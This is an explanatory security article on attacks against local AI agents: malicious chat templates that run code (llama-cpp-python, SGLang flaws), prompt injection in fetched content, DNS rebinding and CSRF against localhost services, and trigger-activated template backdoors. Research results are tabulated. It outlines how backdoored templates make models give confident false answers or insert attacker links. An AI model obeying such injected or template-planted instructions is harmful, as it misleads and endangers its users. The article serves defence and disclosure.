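# Attacks on locally run AI agents through chat templates, poisoned content and browser access to localhost

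## How a local agent works and where an attacker can enter

A local agent is a program on a user's computer that lets a language model act through tools such as a shell (the command line), the file system or a web browser. The model may run on the same computer or on a company's servers, but the tools act on the user's machine, usually with the user's permissions. Examples include a coding assistant that edits a project and runs its tests, and OpenClaw, which takes requests by chat and carries them out on its owner's computer.

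A local agent consists of several programs that exchange messages over connections inside the machine, and people who set one up tend to assume that outsiders can't reach them. Attackers have three main ways in. They can tamper with the chat template, a small program that formats everything the model reads. They can plant instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a log file. Or they can publish a web page whose script runs in the user's browser and reaches a service meant only for programs on that machine. Documented cases from 2024 include a flaw that let a chat template run code on the computer that loaded it, and another that let a web page send commands to a local model server. A case from August 2026 combines the first and third routes. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), a web page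 could rewrite the chat template of a local model that served an agent.

### One request through the agent

Suppose a user types "Summarise the open bugs on this project's page" into an agent whose model runs locally.

1. The agent program builds a list of messages. Standing instructions from the agent's developer come first, under the role "system", and the request follows under the role "user". The program also attaches a description of the tools on offer.
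2. The agent program sends the list to the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests. Ollama and llama.cpp's server are two common ones. The request travels to localhost, the address (usually 127.0.0.1) by which a computer reaches services on itself. Another name for it is loopback.
3. The inference server runs the chat template, which turns the list into a single text.
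4. The model continues that text. Its output may be an answer, or it may be a tool call: a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the browser and the address of the project's page.
5. The agent program reads the tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the list as a new message. Then it goes back to step 2, and it keeps going round until the model produces an ordinary answer.

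The model only produces text. At step 5, the agent program acts on that text by changing files and running commands, so anyone who can influence the text can influence what happens on the machine, within the agent's permissions. Some agents ask the user to approve risky actions first, which limits the damage if the user reads the requests.

Many set-ups also include a gateway and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are additional programs that listen for connections. The gateway is a local server through which an agent such as OpenClaw receives commands and manages its sessions and devices. MCP is an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data sources. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) places MCP servers between the agent and its tools, and notes that they run either in the cloud or on the developer's own machine.

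When the model is remote, its provider applies the template on its own servers. That removes the local template as a way in, but the agent still reads outside content and its gateway still listens on localhost.

### What the template does to a conversation

A language model receives text from the developer, the user and web pages in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used model library, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens and that a conversation is one such sequence. The chat template writes the conversation out in the format the model's developers used to train it, with special markers where each message begins and ends.

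After the agent in the example fetches the project's page, its list holds three messages. The table shows them before and after rendering. Real markers differ between model families, so the table describes the markers in words.

| Message as the agent program stores it | What the template writes into the single text |
|---|---|
| Role: system. Content: "You are a coding assistant. Ask before you delete anything." | A marker that opens a system message, the two sentences, a closing marker |
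| Role: user. Content: "Summarise the open bugs on this project's page." | A marker that opens a user message, the sentence, a closing marker |
| Role: tool. Content: the text of the web page | A marker that opens a tool result, the whole text of the page, a closing marker |
| (no message) | A marker that opens the assistant's reply, where the model begins to write |

Without the final marker, shown in the last row, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, Hugging Face warns. The markers must also match the model. Hugging Face compares two models that developers fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, but that expect different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. Users therefore depend on the template that comes with the model, and few have any reason to open it.

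Most templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions, loops and text functions; Ollama uses Go's template language instead. The GGUF format stores compressed model weights and metadata, including the template, in a single file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stress that the inference engine executes the template on every call, before the model processes anything. The template is code from whoever last repackaged the file, though most people take it for a formatting layer.

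The order and the roles matter because developers train chat models to give system text the most weight. Fogel and colleagues describe the system position as the top of the model's instruction hierarchy. The model learns this hierarchy in training, and the inference server does not enforce it. If the template adds a sentence to the system message, the model cannot distinguish it from the developer's own text. An attacker can exploit this with a template backdoor, which is a template altered to add hidden instructions, either always or only when a certain phrase appears.

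The third message in the table causes a different problem. It puts text from a web page, written by a stranger, in the same stream as the user's request, a few markers later.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in the text it reads. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the model, for instance by typing into a company's public chatbot. In the indirect form, the instructions arrive inside content that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page, an email, a file or the output of a tool. For example, one of the bug reports on the project's page could contain an instruction for coding assistants to copy the user's access keys into a reply, which the model then follows.

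Fogel and colleagues summarize the research on indirect prompt injection as showing that models cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from content embedded in retrieved documents or tool outputs. Marking the page as a tool result helps, because models can be trained to treat such text as data, but it does not give the guarantee that a file permission does.

The person using an agent on a personal computer is normally its owner, so the direct form of attack matters mainly when an outsider can reach the agent's local connections and send messages that appear to come from the owner. The attacker then doesn't need to trick the model, because it handles those messages as the user's own requests.

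### Why localhost does not keep web pages out

A service that listens only on 127.0.0.1 accepts no connections from other computers. But the browser runs on the same computer, and any page the user opens can run a script that makes the browser send requests. Hubert Chao, a Chrome engineer, told web-standards reviewers when he asked them to look at a remedy that public sites can abuse the browser as a "confused deputy". This is an old computer security term for a program that has access the attacker lacks and can be made to use it on the attacker's behalf.

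Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in an address. `http://127.0.0.1:3000` and `http://127.0.0.1:11434` are different origins because their ports differ, and a page on the public web belongs to a third. Broadly, the policy lets a page send information to another origin but not read the response. W3C explains that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, which the web could not exist without.

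Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) is the set of rules by which a server lets other sites read its data. The browser adds an Origin header to the request, naming the site whose page sent it. The server's reply may carry a header that names the origins allowed to read it, or an asterisk for all of them. Without that permission, the script gets an error. MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* also describes a check that matters more for local agents. Before some requests, the browser sends a "preflight" to ask whether the server accepts the real request, and it drops the real request if the answer is no. The browser sends no preflight for requests that an old-fashioned web form could have produced. These include simple GET requests, which fetch something, and POST requests, which submit something, if the POST declares its content as form data or plain text.

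A web page that cannot read a local service's reply may still be able to make the service act. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), the page makes the visitor's browser send a request that another service wrongly accepts. MDN explains that CORS lets form-like requests through because anyone writing a server already had to guard against CSRF, but developers of small local tools often did not. A tool that expects JSON, the usual data format of such interfaces, gets some protection because a request that declares JSON triggers a preflight. The tool loses that protection if it parses the body as JSON regardless of the declared type, or if it starts an action on a plain GET.

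On ordinary websites, CSRF relies on cookies, which the browser may attach to the forged request so that the site treats it as coming from the logged-in user. Local services are more exposed because they often have no login or cookies. The security newsletter Educated Guesswork points out that when a server doesn't use cookies for access control, a browser's place on the network is itself a form of authority. Ollama's interface has no authentication, as The Hacker News notes, so anyone who can get a request through to it can use it.

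WebSockets are even more exposed. A WebSocket is a lasting two-way connection between a page and a server, and many agents use one for their control channel because it lets the server report progress as it happens. Browsers do not apply the same-origin policy to WebSockets. They send the Origin header with the opening request and leave the server to decide whether to accept the connection. If the server skips the check, a page from any site can send it commands and, unlike in plain CSRF, read the replies.

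### The two meanings of 0.0.0.0

The address 0.0.0.0 appears repeatedly in these attacks in two unrelated roles. As a listening address, it means "every network interface on this machine". A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from the machine itself, from any network the machine has joined, such as an office's or a café's, and from the internet if no firewall blocks them. People choose it for convenience, often so that a program inside a container (an isolated environment on the same machine) can reach a server outside it.

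On macOS and Linux, a connection to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine itself, although the address should not work as a destination. Web pages could therefore use it to reach local servers, bypassing browser protections that blocked only the usual localhost address. Restricting a server to 127.0.0.1 did not prevent this. Lumelsky, of the security company Oligo, wrote in June 2025 that Chromium and Firefox still had not closed this gap, which by his count was 19 years old.

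### DNS rebinding, step by step

The same-origin policy still stops an ordinary page from reading a local service's replies, but Domain Name System (DNS) rebinding removes that limit. DNS translates names into numerical addresses, which the domain's owner chooses. The same-origin policy compares names, schemes and ports, but not addresses. An attacker can therefore change the domain's address to the local service's after the page has loaded, and the browser will still treat the name as the page's own site.

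In the example below, a local service listens on 127.0.0.1, port 3000, and the attacker owns the invented domain `weather.example`. The attacker also serves the page on port 3000, because the ports must match. The Host header is the request field containing the server name and port the browser addressed.

| Step | Address behind the name | Origin header | Host header |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user opens `http://weather.example:3000` | 203.0.113.10, the attacker's server | none, as usual for opening a page | `weather.example:3000` |
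| 2. The attacker's server returns a page with a script. The DNS answer was valid for only a few seconds | 203.0.113.10 | no new request | no new request |
| 3. The attacker's DNS server switches its answer, and the script waits for the old one to expire | changes to 127.0.0.1 | no request | no request |
| 4. The script sends a POST request to `http://weather.example:3000`, and the browser looks the name up again | 127.0.0.1, the user's own machine | `http://weather.example:3000` | `weather.example:3000` |
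| 5. The local service replies, and the script reads the reply | 127.0.0.1 | no new request | no new request |

At step 5 the browser allows the read because the page appears to be reading from its own site. The technique is much older than local agents. van Ieperen (2026) writes in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis on browser defences, that Tavis Ormandy used it in 2017 to run code through the Transmission file-sharing program. Doussot (2024), who reported a rebinding flaw in Ollama for the security firm NCC Group in *Technical Advisory*, writes that the attack can take as little as three seconds once the browser has connected to the malicious server.

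A local service can reject the request at step 4 by checking its Host header, which the browser sets from the hostname in the requested URL and the script cannot change. Doussot recommends that a service on 127.0.0.1, port 3000, accept only requests whose Host is exactly `127.0.0.1:3000` or `localhost:3000`.

Without rebinding, the same script sends its request straight to 127.0.0.1:3000, so the Host header is correct but Origin contains the attacker's domain. A server needs to check both headers, each against a fixed list of permitted values. Comparing them with each other instead is an easy mistake, because a match normally means that a page is talking to its own server. After rebinding, however, they match because both contain the attacker's domain. According to The Hacker News, Ollama's CORS layer allowed a request for this reason in the NemoClaw case, where the Host check was off because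 the server listened on 0.0.0.0.

An origin check can also fail by comparing names too loosely. Van Ieperen cites ASUS driver software that accepted any origin containing the company's domain name, so an attacker could register a longer domain that included it. Origin checks also miss some requests after rebinding, because the browser then treats the attacker's requests as same-origin and leaves the Origin header out of same-origin GET requests. Checking the Host header catches these requests.

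Neither header is reliable when a request comes from a program other than a browser, because such a program can set both to any value. Doussot calls for authentication on a service that listens on any interface others can reach. A secret token shared only with the legitimate client also protects against requests from other web pages. Lumelsky reports that Anthropic added both a token and an Origin check when it fixed its MCP Inspector tool in 2025.

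### The permission that browsers now ask for

Browser makers have started to restrict web pages' access to localhost. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard from a group where browser developers work on proposals, sorts addresses into public, local (the home or office network) and loopback. A page from a public address needs the user's permission to connect to a local or loopback address. The draft counts 0.0.0.0 as loopback, so the rule also covers pages that use it as another name for localhost.

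Chrome began asking users for permission before allowing such requests in version 142, according to Chromestatus's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Visualware, whose network-testing software the change affected, dates that version to October 2025 and Chrome 147, which extended the prompt to WebSockets, to April 2026. Firefox introduced the permission gradually on desktop over versions 151 to 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that version 154 extended it to WebSockets. Apple has said it intends to support the standard, van Ieperen notes.

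On paper, these rules should block most rebinding attacks. Most local services use unencrypted HTTP, so the attacker's page must use it too, because rebinding only works if the schemes match. The draft refuses loopback access to public pages loaded over unencrypted HTTP, without showing a prompt. Van Ieperen's thesis concludes that the permission effectively mitigates traditional rebinding, but it also lists protection against rebinding as a subject for future work, so the claim could use more testing.

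According to the draft, Chromium checks requests from scripts and embedded frames but not the navigation of a whole window, so an attacker can still use a navigation to deliver a forged GET request. The permission prompt also helps only if people read it. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 websites and found many local requests with mundane explanations, such as bot detection and code that developers had forgotten to remove. Users who keep seeing the prompt for no good reason may learn to click "allow".

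### Sorting the attacks

Only some of these attacks are prompt injection, although reports often file all of them under that name. Prompt injection would fail against a model that never followed instructions from untrusted sources. The malicious bug report in the example is an attack of this kind, and no one has a complete fix for it. A WebSocket server that accepts commands from any page would be just as exposed with such a model. This is an ordinary software flaw that gives an attacker control of the agent, and the developer can fix it with a header check or a token.

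Some template attacks exploit a software flaw, while others use the template engine as designed. In CVE-2024-34359, a flaw in the llama-cpp-python library, the template engine ran without a sandbox (a restriction on what code can access), so a malicious template could execute code on the host. A patch fixed this flaw. A template backdoor uses only features that every template engine must support, and Fogel and colleagues point out that patched systems remain exposed to it. The backdoor puts its instruction in the system text, which the model is supposed to follow and trusts most, so resistance to untrusted content does not help.

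The table sorts the attacks by where the attacker gets in and what he obtains first.

| Entry point | Code runs on the host | The agent is commanded | The model is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The template engine executes code hidden in the template | The template adds hidden instructions to what the model reads | The altered template arrives inside the model file |
| Content | The agent runs a command that the content asked for | The model follows instructions in a page, log or file | Only if the agent has a tool that can change the model's settings |
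| Local connection | A web page reaches a service that starts programs | A web page reaches the gateway and gives orders as the user | A web page reaches the inference server and rewrites the template |

The columns overlap in practice. An agent with shell access will run code for whoever controls it, and an attacker who rewrites a template through a local connection can keep controlling the agent after the user closes the web page.

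## Templates that run code on the host: llama-cpp-python and later cases

If the template engine lets chat templates run ordinary program code, a malicious template can take over a computer before the model produces any output. The code runs inside the inference server with the permissions of whoever started it, usually the owner on a personal computer. No tool call passes through the agent program, so the agent program doesn't prompt the user for approval. The model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help either, because the model isn't involved.

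### How formatting turns into code

In simplified form, a chat template does this:

```
for each message in messages:
    write the opening marker for message.role
    write message.content
    write the closing marker
```

Here `message.content` is an expression, which the engine evaluates and replaces with the result. Jinja2 is a Python library, and the values it passes to a template are ordinary Python objects, so an expression can reach much more than the words of a message. Every Python object has internal attributes, whose names begin with underscores. One of them gives the type of a piece of text. Others lead from that type to the common ancestor of all types, and then to every type the running program has loaded. Some of those types have methods that give a template access to the functions Python uses to start other programs. An attacker can chain these steps into one expression that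 runs a command on the host when an unrestricted engine evaluates it.

Security researchers call this server-side template injection. The name comes from attacks on websites, where the attacker must insert an expression into a template that the site's owner wrote. A model's publisher has an easier task because they write the whole template. They only need a victim whose software evaluates it without restrictions.

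The risk comes from the software that extracts the template from a GGUF file and evaluates it, since the format itself has no feature for running programs. The same file can therefore be harmless in one inference server and run code in another. Ollama's Go templates, for instance, can call only the functions and methods that the host program exposes to them. The known cases of code execution involve Python programs that use Jinja2.

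### CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python

The first well-known case was in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, credits Patrick Peng with discovering in 2024 that malicious Jinja templates could run arbitrary code. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-34359 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The advisory that GitLab carries in its vulnerability database traces the template's path through the library:

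1. A program creates a `Llama` object, which represents the model, from a GGUF file. Most of the work at this point concerns the tokenizer and hardware settings.
2. The same step reads the chat template from the file's metadata and passes it to a component named `Jinja2ChatFormatter`.
3. That component parses the template with `jinja2.Environment`, the ordinary Jinja2 engine, which has no sandbox.
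4. When the program builds a prompt, the component renders the template. Any hostile expression in it runs at this point.

Fogel describes the code as running while the model loads, but according to the advisory, the library renders the template when it constructs a prompt. The difference hardly matters to most victims, because they load a chat model to chat with it. It matters more to someone who only wants to inspect a suspicious model. By the advisory's account, loading the model should not by itself render the template, but reading the metadata with a tool that never renders templates is safer.

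*CVE-2024-34359*, a page by the software security company Kodem, lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected and 0.2.72 as fixed. Many people have the library only because another program installed it. Running `pip show llama-cpp-python` in the Python environment the agent or server uses prints the installed version.

GitHub published its advisory on 13 May 2024, according to *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. OSV lists the severity as 9.6 out of 10. The score reflects an attack over a network that is easy to carry out and needs no account on the victim's machine, but requires the victim to act, in this case by loading the attacker's model.

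It is less clear whether anyone used the flaw against real victims. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), which rates the severity at 9.7, marks the flaw as absent from the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It also shows a high score, 61.8%, on EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to try a given flaw within the next 30 days. That score is a forecast, so it doesn't show that attacks have happened. Absence from the catalogue is also weak evidence, because the catalogue lists only confirmed cases and a template that stole a few passwords from a home computer might never be noticed.

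### What a Jinja2 sandbox forbids and what it permits

Jinja2 comes with a restricted engine, `SandboxedEnvironment`, for templates that the program's developer did not write. It checks every attribute before fetching it, blocks names that begin with an underscore and a list of other Python internals, and stops with an error if a template tries to use them. This stops the attack at its first step, because the template can no longer get from a string to its type.

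A stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, also blocks methods that change the lists and dictionaries a template receives. A template needs to read the conversation but has little reason to edit the program's copy of it. Hugging Face's Transformers library already uses this version for chat templates, so developers of other inference software have a working example to follow.

| What the template tries to do | Ordinary engine | Sandbox | Immutable sandbox |
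|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Python's internal attributes to functions that start programs | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Add or delete entries in the program's list of messages | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Call a function that the host program has supplied | Allowed | Allowed, unless the program marks it unsafe | Allowed, unless the program marks it unsafe |
| Loop for a very long time or produce an enormous text | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
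| Read the user's message and test whether it contains a certain word | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write extra sentences into the text the model reads | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The developer of the inference server is partly responsible for the third row. If the server gives templates a function that can read any file, the sandbox will let a template call it. For the fourth row, Jinja2's sandbox limits the length of a single numerical range, but a template can nest loops, so a server that renders untrusted templates also needs limits on time and memory.

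Jinja2's maintainers have fixed several flaws that let templates escape the sandbox. Version 3.1.6, released in March 2025, fixed one that let a template bypass the attribute check through a built-in filter. A server that uses the sandbox with an old version of Jinja2 may still be vulnerable to such templates.

### The same omission in SGLang

Two years after Peng's discovery, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, an open-source framework for serving language models. SGLang is more common on dedicated servers than on laptops, but its interface is compatible with OpenAI's, so a user can connect a local agent to it much as they would to any other inference server.

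Stuart Beck reported the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC published a note on it on 20 April 2026. The flaw is in SGLang's reranking endpoint, the address to which a program sends a query and a set of documents to have the documents sorted by relevance. A search tool might use the endpoint to choose which passages to show a model.

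The attack begins with a GGUF file whose chat template contains a malicious expression and a phrase that makes SGLang run the vulnerable part of its code. This phrase is in the template, whereas the trigger of a template backdoor usually appears in the conversation. After the victim downloads and loads the model, nothing happens until a request reaches the reranking endpoint. SGLang then renders the template with the unrestricted `jinja2.Environment`, and the attacker's Python code runs with the permissions of the SGLang service.

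The request can be an ordinary one from a legitimate user, but CERT/CC considers servers that expose the interface to untrusted networks to be at the highest risk. One likely reason is that the attacker can then send the request himself instead of waiting for a user to do it. Unlike in an attack that needs only an open port, he still has to get his model onto the server first.

CERT/CC recommends replacing the ordinary template engine with `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. SGLang's maintainers did not respond while CERT/CC was coordinating the disclosure, and a 27 April revision of the note still listed no patch. There seems to be a later fix, since *CVE-2026-5760*, by the cloud security company Wiz, limits the flaw to versions before 0.5.11. Wiz also traces the flaw to one short function that sets up the template engine for reranking.

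Software of this size may render templates in more than one place, and protecting the chat function does not protect a reranking function that has its own template engine. To check a project, a developer can search its code for every place that creates a `jinja2.Environment` and work out whether text from a model file can reach it.

The Hacker News (2026) puts the SGLang flaw in the same class as Peng's, and the two advisories support this. It also writes that vLLM, another popular inference server, closed "the same attack surface" in late 2025 with its fix for CVE-2025-61620, but that flaw is less similar. It has a severity of only 6.5, and vLLM's developers described it as a denial of service in which someone who could supply a template with a request could exhaust the server's processor or memory. This is a nuisance, and a serious one on a shared server, but it does not give the attacker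 control of the machine.

### Unsloth and other flaws in model loaders

A template is only one of the files and settings that a program reads when it loads a model, so code execution during loading does not by itself point to the template. On 27 October 2026 the security company Pillar Security published Fogel's *Trust Disabled, Code Executed*, about arbitrary code execution in the model loader of Unsloth, a toolkit for fine-tuning models. The title refers to the loader and not to a template, so the case should not count as a template attack without further evidence, even though Fogel's earlier work was on poisoned templates.

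The words "trust disabled" probably refer to the `trust_remote_code` setting. Some models come with their own Python code, and libraries such as Transformers run it only if the user turns this setting on. Many organisations forbid turning it on because they reasonably assume that leaving it off keeps a model's code from running.

A flaw in Transformers itself shows how that assumption can fail even without a template. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, in which the code gets in through `config.json`, the file that describes a model's architecture. In its hypothetical example, an engineer at a financial company loads a new model with one line of Python and leaves `trust_remote_code` off, as company policy requires. The model works normally in her tests, but a script has meanwhile read her cloud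 credentials, the keys she uses to log in to other machines and the connection details of her project's database.

The sandbox that Transformers uses for chat templates could not have helped her, because the template engine was not involved. Turning off `trust_remote_code` would not have protected a user of llama-cpp-python in early 2024 either, because the library evaluated the template anyway. People who run downloaded models therefore need both sandboxed templates and `trust_remote_code` turned off. Running the inference server under a separate account, or in a container that cannot read their keys and personal files, limits the damage from the next such flaw.

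### Text that a sandbox lets through

A sandbox controls which Python objects a template can reach. It cannot detect malicious instructions in the text that the template writes for the model, and it cannot block all such text, because writing it is the template's purpose. Legitimate templates also add their own sentences, for example to explain how the model should format a tool call. A template backdoor therefore works just as well in a fully patched engine.

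Attackers have already used this gap to spread ordinary malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which don't show that anyone's computer was infected. Five models in more than three million is a very low rate, although the scan would have missed any malicious models it wasn't designed to detect.

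In the main campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, attackers hid a Windows remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the computer) at the end of GGUF files, after the model's weights. They published the files with the trojan inside and only later altered the chat template to make the model print a command that unpacks the trojan.

The template only has to put an instruction into the text the model reads, without starting a program itself, and any sandboxed engine will render that instruction without an error. The command then appears in the model's answer, and a user who trusts the model may copy it into a terminal. If the model serves an agent with shell access, the agent may run the command itself.

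## Hidden instructions in a downloaded model's template

The Mir2k templates made the model print a command in every reply, so anyone who chatted with it could see that something was wrong. Pillar Security had described a less obvious attack in July 2025. Its template adds an instruction only when the user's message contains a chosen phrase. Fogel demonstrated it on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. When a user asked for a web page, the altered template added an instruction to include a malicious script. Requests for jokes, recipes or general advice got ordinary answers.

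Fogel (2026) recounts in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that he met Omer Hofman of Fujitsu Research of Europe at a security conference where he presented the attack. Their teams then tested it on 18 models, which gives better evidence of how widely it works than a demonstration on one model.

### The attacker as redistributor

Companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually publish them at full size. Volunteers compress them into the GGUF files that most people run at home. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories.

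Like other redistributors, the attacker downloads a GGUF file and uploads it under his own account, but first he adds a few lines to the chat template. He doesn't need training data or access to the victim's computer. He doesn't change the weights, so comparing them with another copy will reveal nothing unusual, and neither will running the model through a standard benchmark.

The attacker needs people to choose his copy of the model. Many users treat a high download count as a sign of safety, but attackers may be able to fake it. In May 2026, a repository impersonating OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and investigators suspect that the attackers inflated both numbers. That repository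 delivered its malware through a loader script rather than a template, but inflated numbers would also mislead someone choosing a GGUF file.

People who run agents are more exposed than people who only chat, because agents depend on tool calls. Fogel notes that models that call tools often need the custom template in their own file, whereas simple chat models often work with a template built into the inference server. Agent users also expect the template to contain complicated logic, so a few extra conditions don't look strange.

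### When the template adds the payload

Fogel and colleagues state the attack as a rule. Let *m* be the conversation, *T* the original template, *T′* the altered template, *τ* the trigger, and *π* the payload, which is the attacker's instruction.

```
T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m))    if the latest user message in m contains τ
T′(m) = T(m)                otherwise
```

The comparison ignores capitalization. "Prepend" means the template inserts the payload as system text at the start, before the agent developer's system message. The extra code takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

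Without the trigger, the backdoored template produces exactly the same text as the clean one, so the model behaves the same with either. Testing therefore won't reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to type the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to be present to activate the backdoor, because he picks a trigger phrase that his intended victims type often and other people rarely type. One file can hold several triggers, each with its own payload for a different group of users.

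The rule also makes the effect hard to investigate. The server renders the whole conversation again for each reply, and the template checks only the latest user message for the trigger. If a user asks the model to explain a strange answer without repeating the trigger, the template leaves the payload out, and the instruction that led to the answer is no longer in the model's input.

A filter for prompt injection typically scans the user's messages, and sometimes tool results, before they reach the inference server. It passes on a harmless phrase such as "please answer precisely", and the server adds the attacker's instruction only afterwards, when it renders the template. To catch the instruction, a filter would have to scan the rendered text inside the server.

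A filter on the model's output could detect an unfamiliar web address or a script that nobody asked for, so Fogel's 2025 claim that the attack bypasses all existing security controls is too strong. The filter would be much less likely to detect a wrong date in an otherwise fluent sentence.

### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from seven families: Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Aya. They ran each model with a clean template and an altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". Each combination used 500 questions from SQuAD, a collection of factual questions with reference answers. The payload was an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers in a confident tone.

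The results for Llama-3.1-8B on llama.cpp show the pattern.

| Template | Trigger | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Absent | 0.960 |
| Clean | Present | 0.950 |
| Altered | Absent | 0.958 |
| Altered | Present | 0.072 |

Average accuracy across all 18 models fell from 0.896 with the clean template and no trigger to 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. Without the trigger, the altered template made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B's scores of 0.960 and 0.958 differ by one answer in 500. The model received identical text in both cases, so the difference probably comes from slight variation in the computation.

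The wrong answers were believable. When the trigger was present, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as Australia's capital and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. People mostly ask questions they don't know the answers to, so they could miss such errors.

In another test, the payload was an instruction to add the attacker's web address to the answer as a helpful reference. The trigger was the phrase "include references if relevant". The researchers tested the address as visible text, in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display, and in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They used 200 prompts per model for each of the first two versions and 100 per model for the Base64 version. No model produced the address unless the template was altered and the trigger was present.

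| Model | Accuracy, clean template, no trigger | Accuracy, altered template and trigger | Visible address | Hidden address | Encoded address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.718 | 0.192 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.072 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.972 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.858 | 0.026 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.900 | 0.676 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
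| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.758 | 0.044 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all 18 | 0.896 | 0.148 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The last three columns give the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker got what he wanted.

Larger models were mostly more vulnerable to the backdoor. Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate of the 18 models with a clean template, answered one question in 500 correctly when the backdoor was triggered. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families were also less accurate under attack than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions come from an attacker, but acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. Qwen3-4B doesn't fit this pattern well, because it produced the visible address every time but still answered two thirds of the factual questions correctly.

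The figures for encoded addresses deserve less confidence than the others. All 18 rates are exact multiples of 0.2, which would be unlikely if each came from 100 independent prompts. The rates for hidden addresses are all multiples of 0.05. The test may have used only a few distinct prompts, each repeated many times, which would make the paper's confidence intervals too narrow. The paper also links larger models to greater success with encoded addresses, but the smallest Llama succeeded in 80% of runs and the 8-billion-parameter Llama in none. These problems don't affect the accuracy test, where the drop is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

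The researchers repeated the tests with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack stayed between 0.020 and 0.098 on all four, so changing the inference server doesn't protect against the attack. Ollama uses Go templates, though, so a GGUF file's Jinja2 template doesn't necessarily take effect there. Ollama users should check the template that Ollama itself holds for the model, which they can print with `ollama show --template` followed by the model's name.

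### BadTemplate: leaving the trigger to the model

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler template that adds the same sentence to the system message in every conversation. The sentence tells the model to give a particular answer if the text contains the trigger, so the model, rather than the template's code, has to detect the trigger.

They tested this on text classification, for instance deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The trigger was either the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie", and the attacker wanted every text containing the trigger put in one class. Some of the texts belonged in that class anyway, so even a model unaffected by the attack would put some of them there. The top row of the table gives the rate at which this would happen with perfect classification. The other rows give the attack's success rates in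 percent when the trigger was "cf".

| | Film reviews, 2 classes | Text messages, 2 classes | News, 4 classes | Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | Product reviews, 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 35.6 |
| Mistral-Small | 100.0 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 16.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 30.7 |
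| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The six open models varied widely. Mistral-Small followed the hidden sentence every time on film reviews but ignored it on product reviews, which were the longest texts. Wang and colleagues suspect that weaker models lose track of the instruction in long texts. The three models they class as closed, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, followed it in at least 91% of runs on every task with either trigger. Outsiders cannot change a remote model's template, so the researchers put the sentence directly into these models' system prompts. The results for these three therefore show how readily they follow such a sentence, but do not demonstrate a practical attack.

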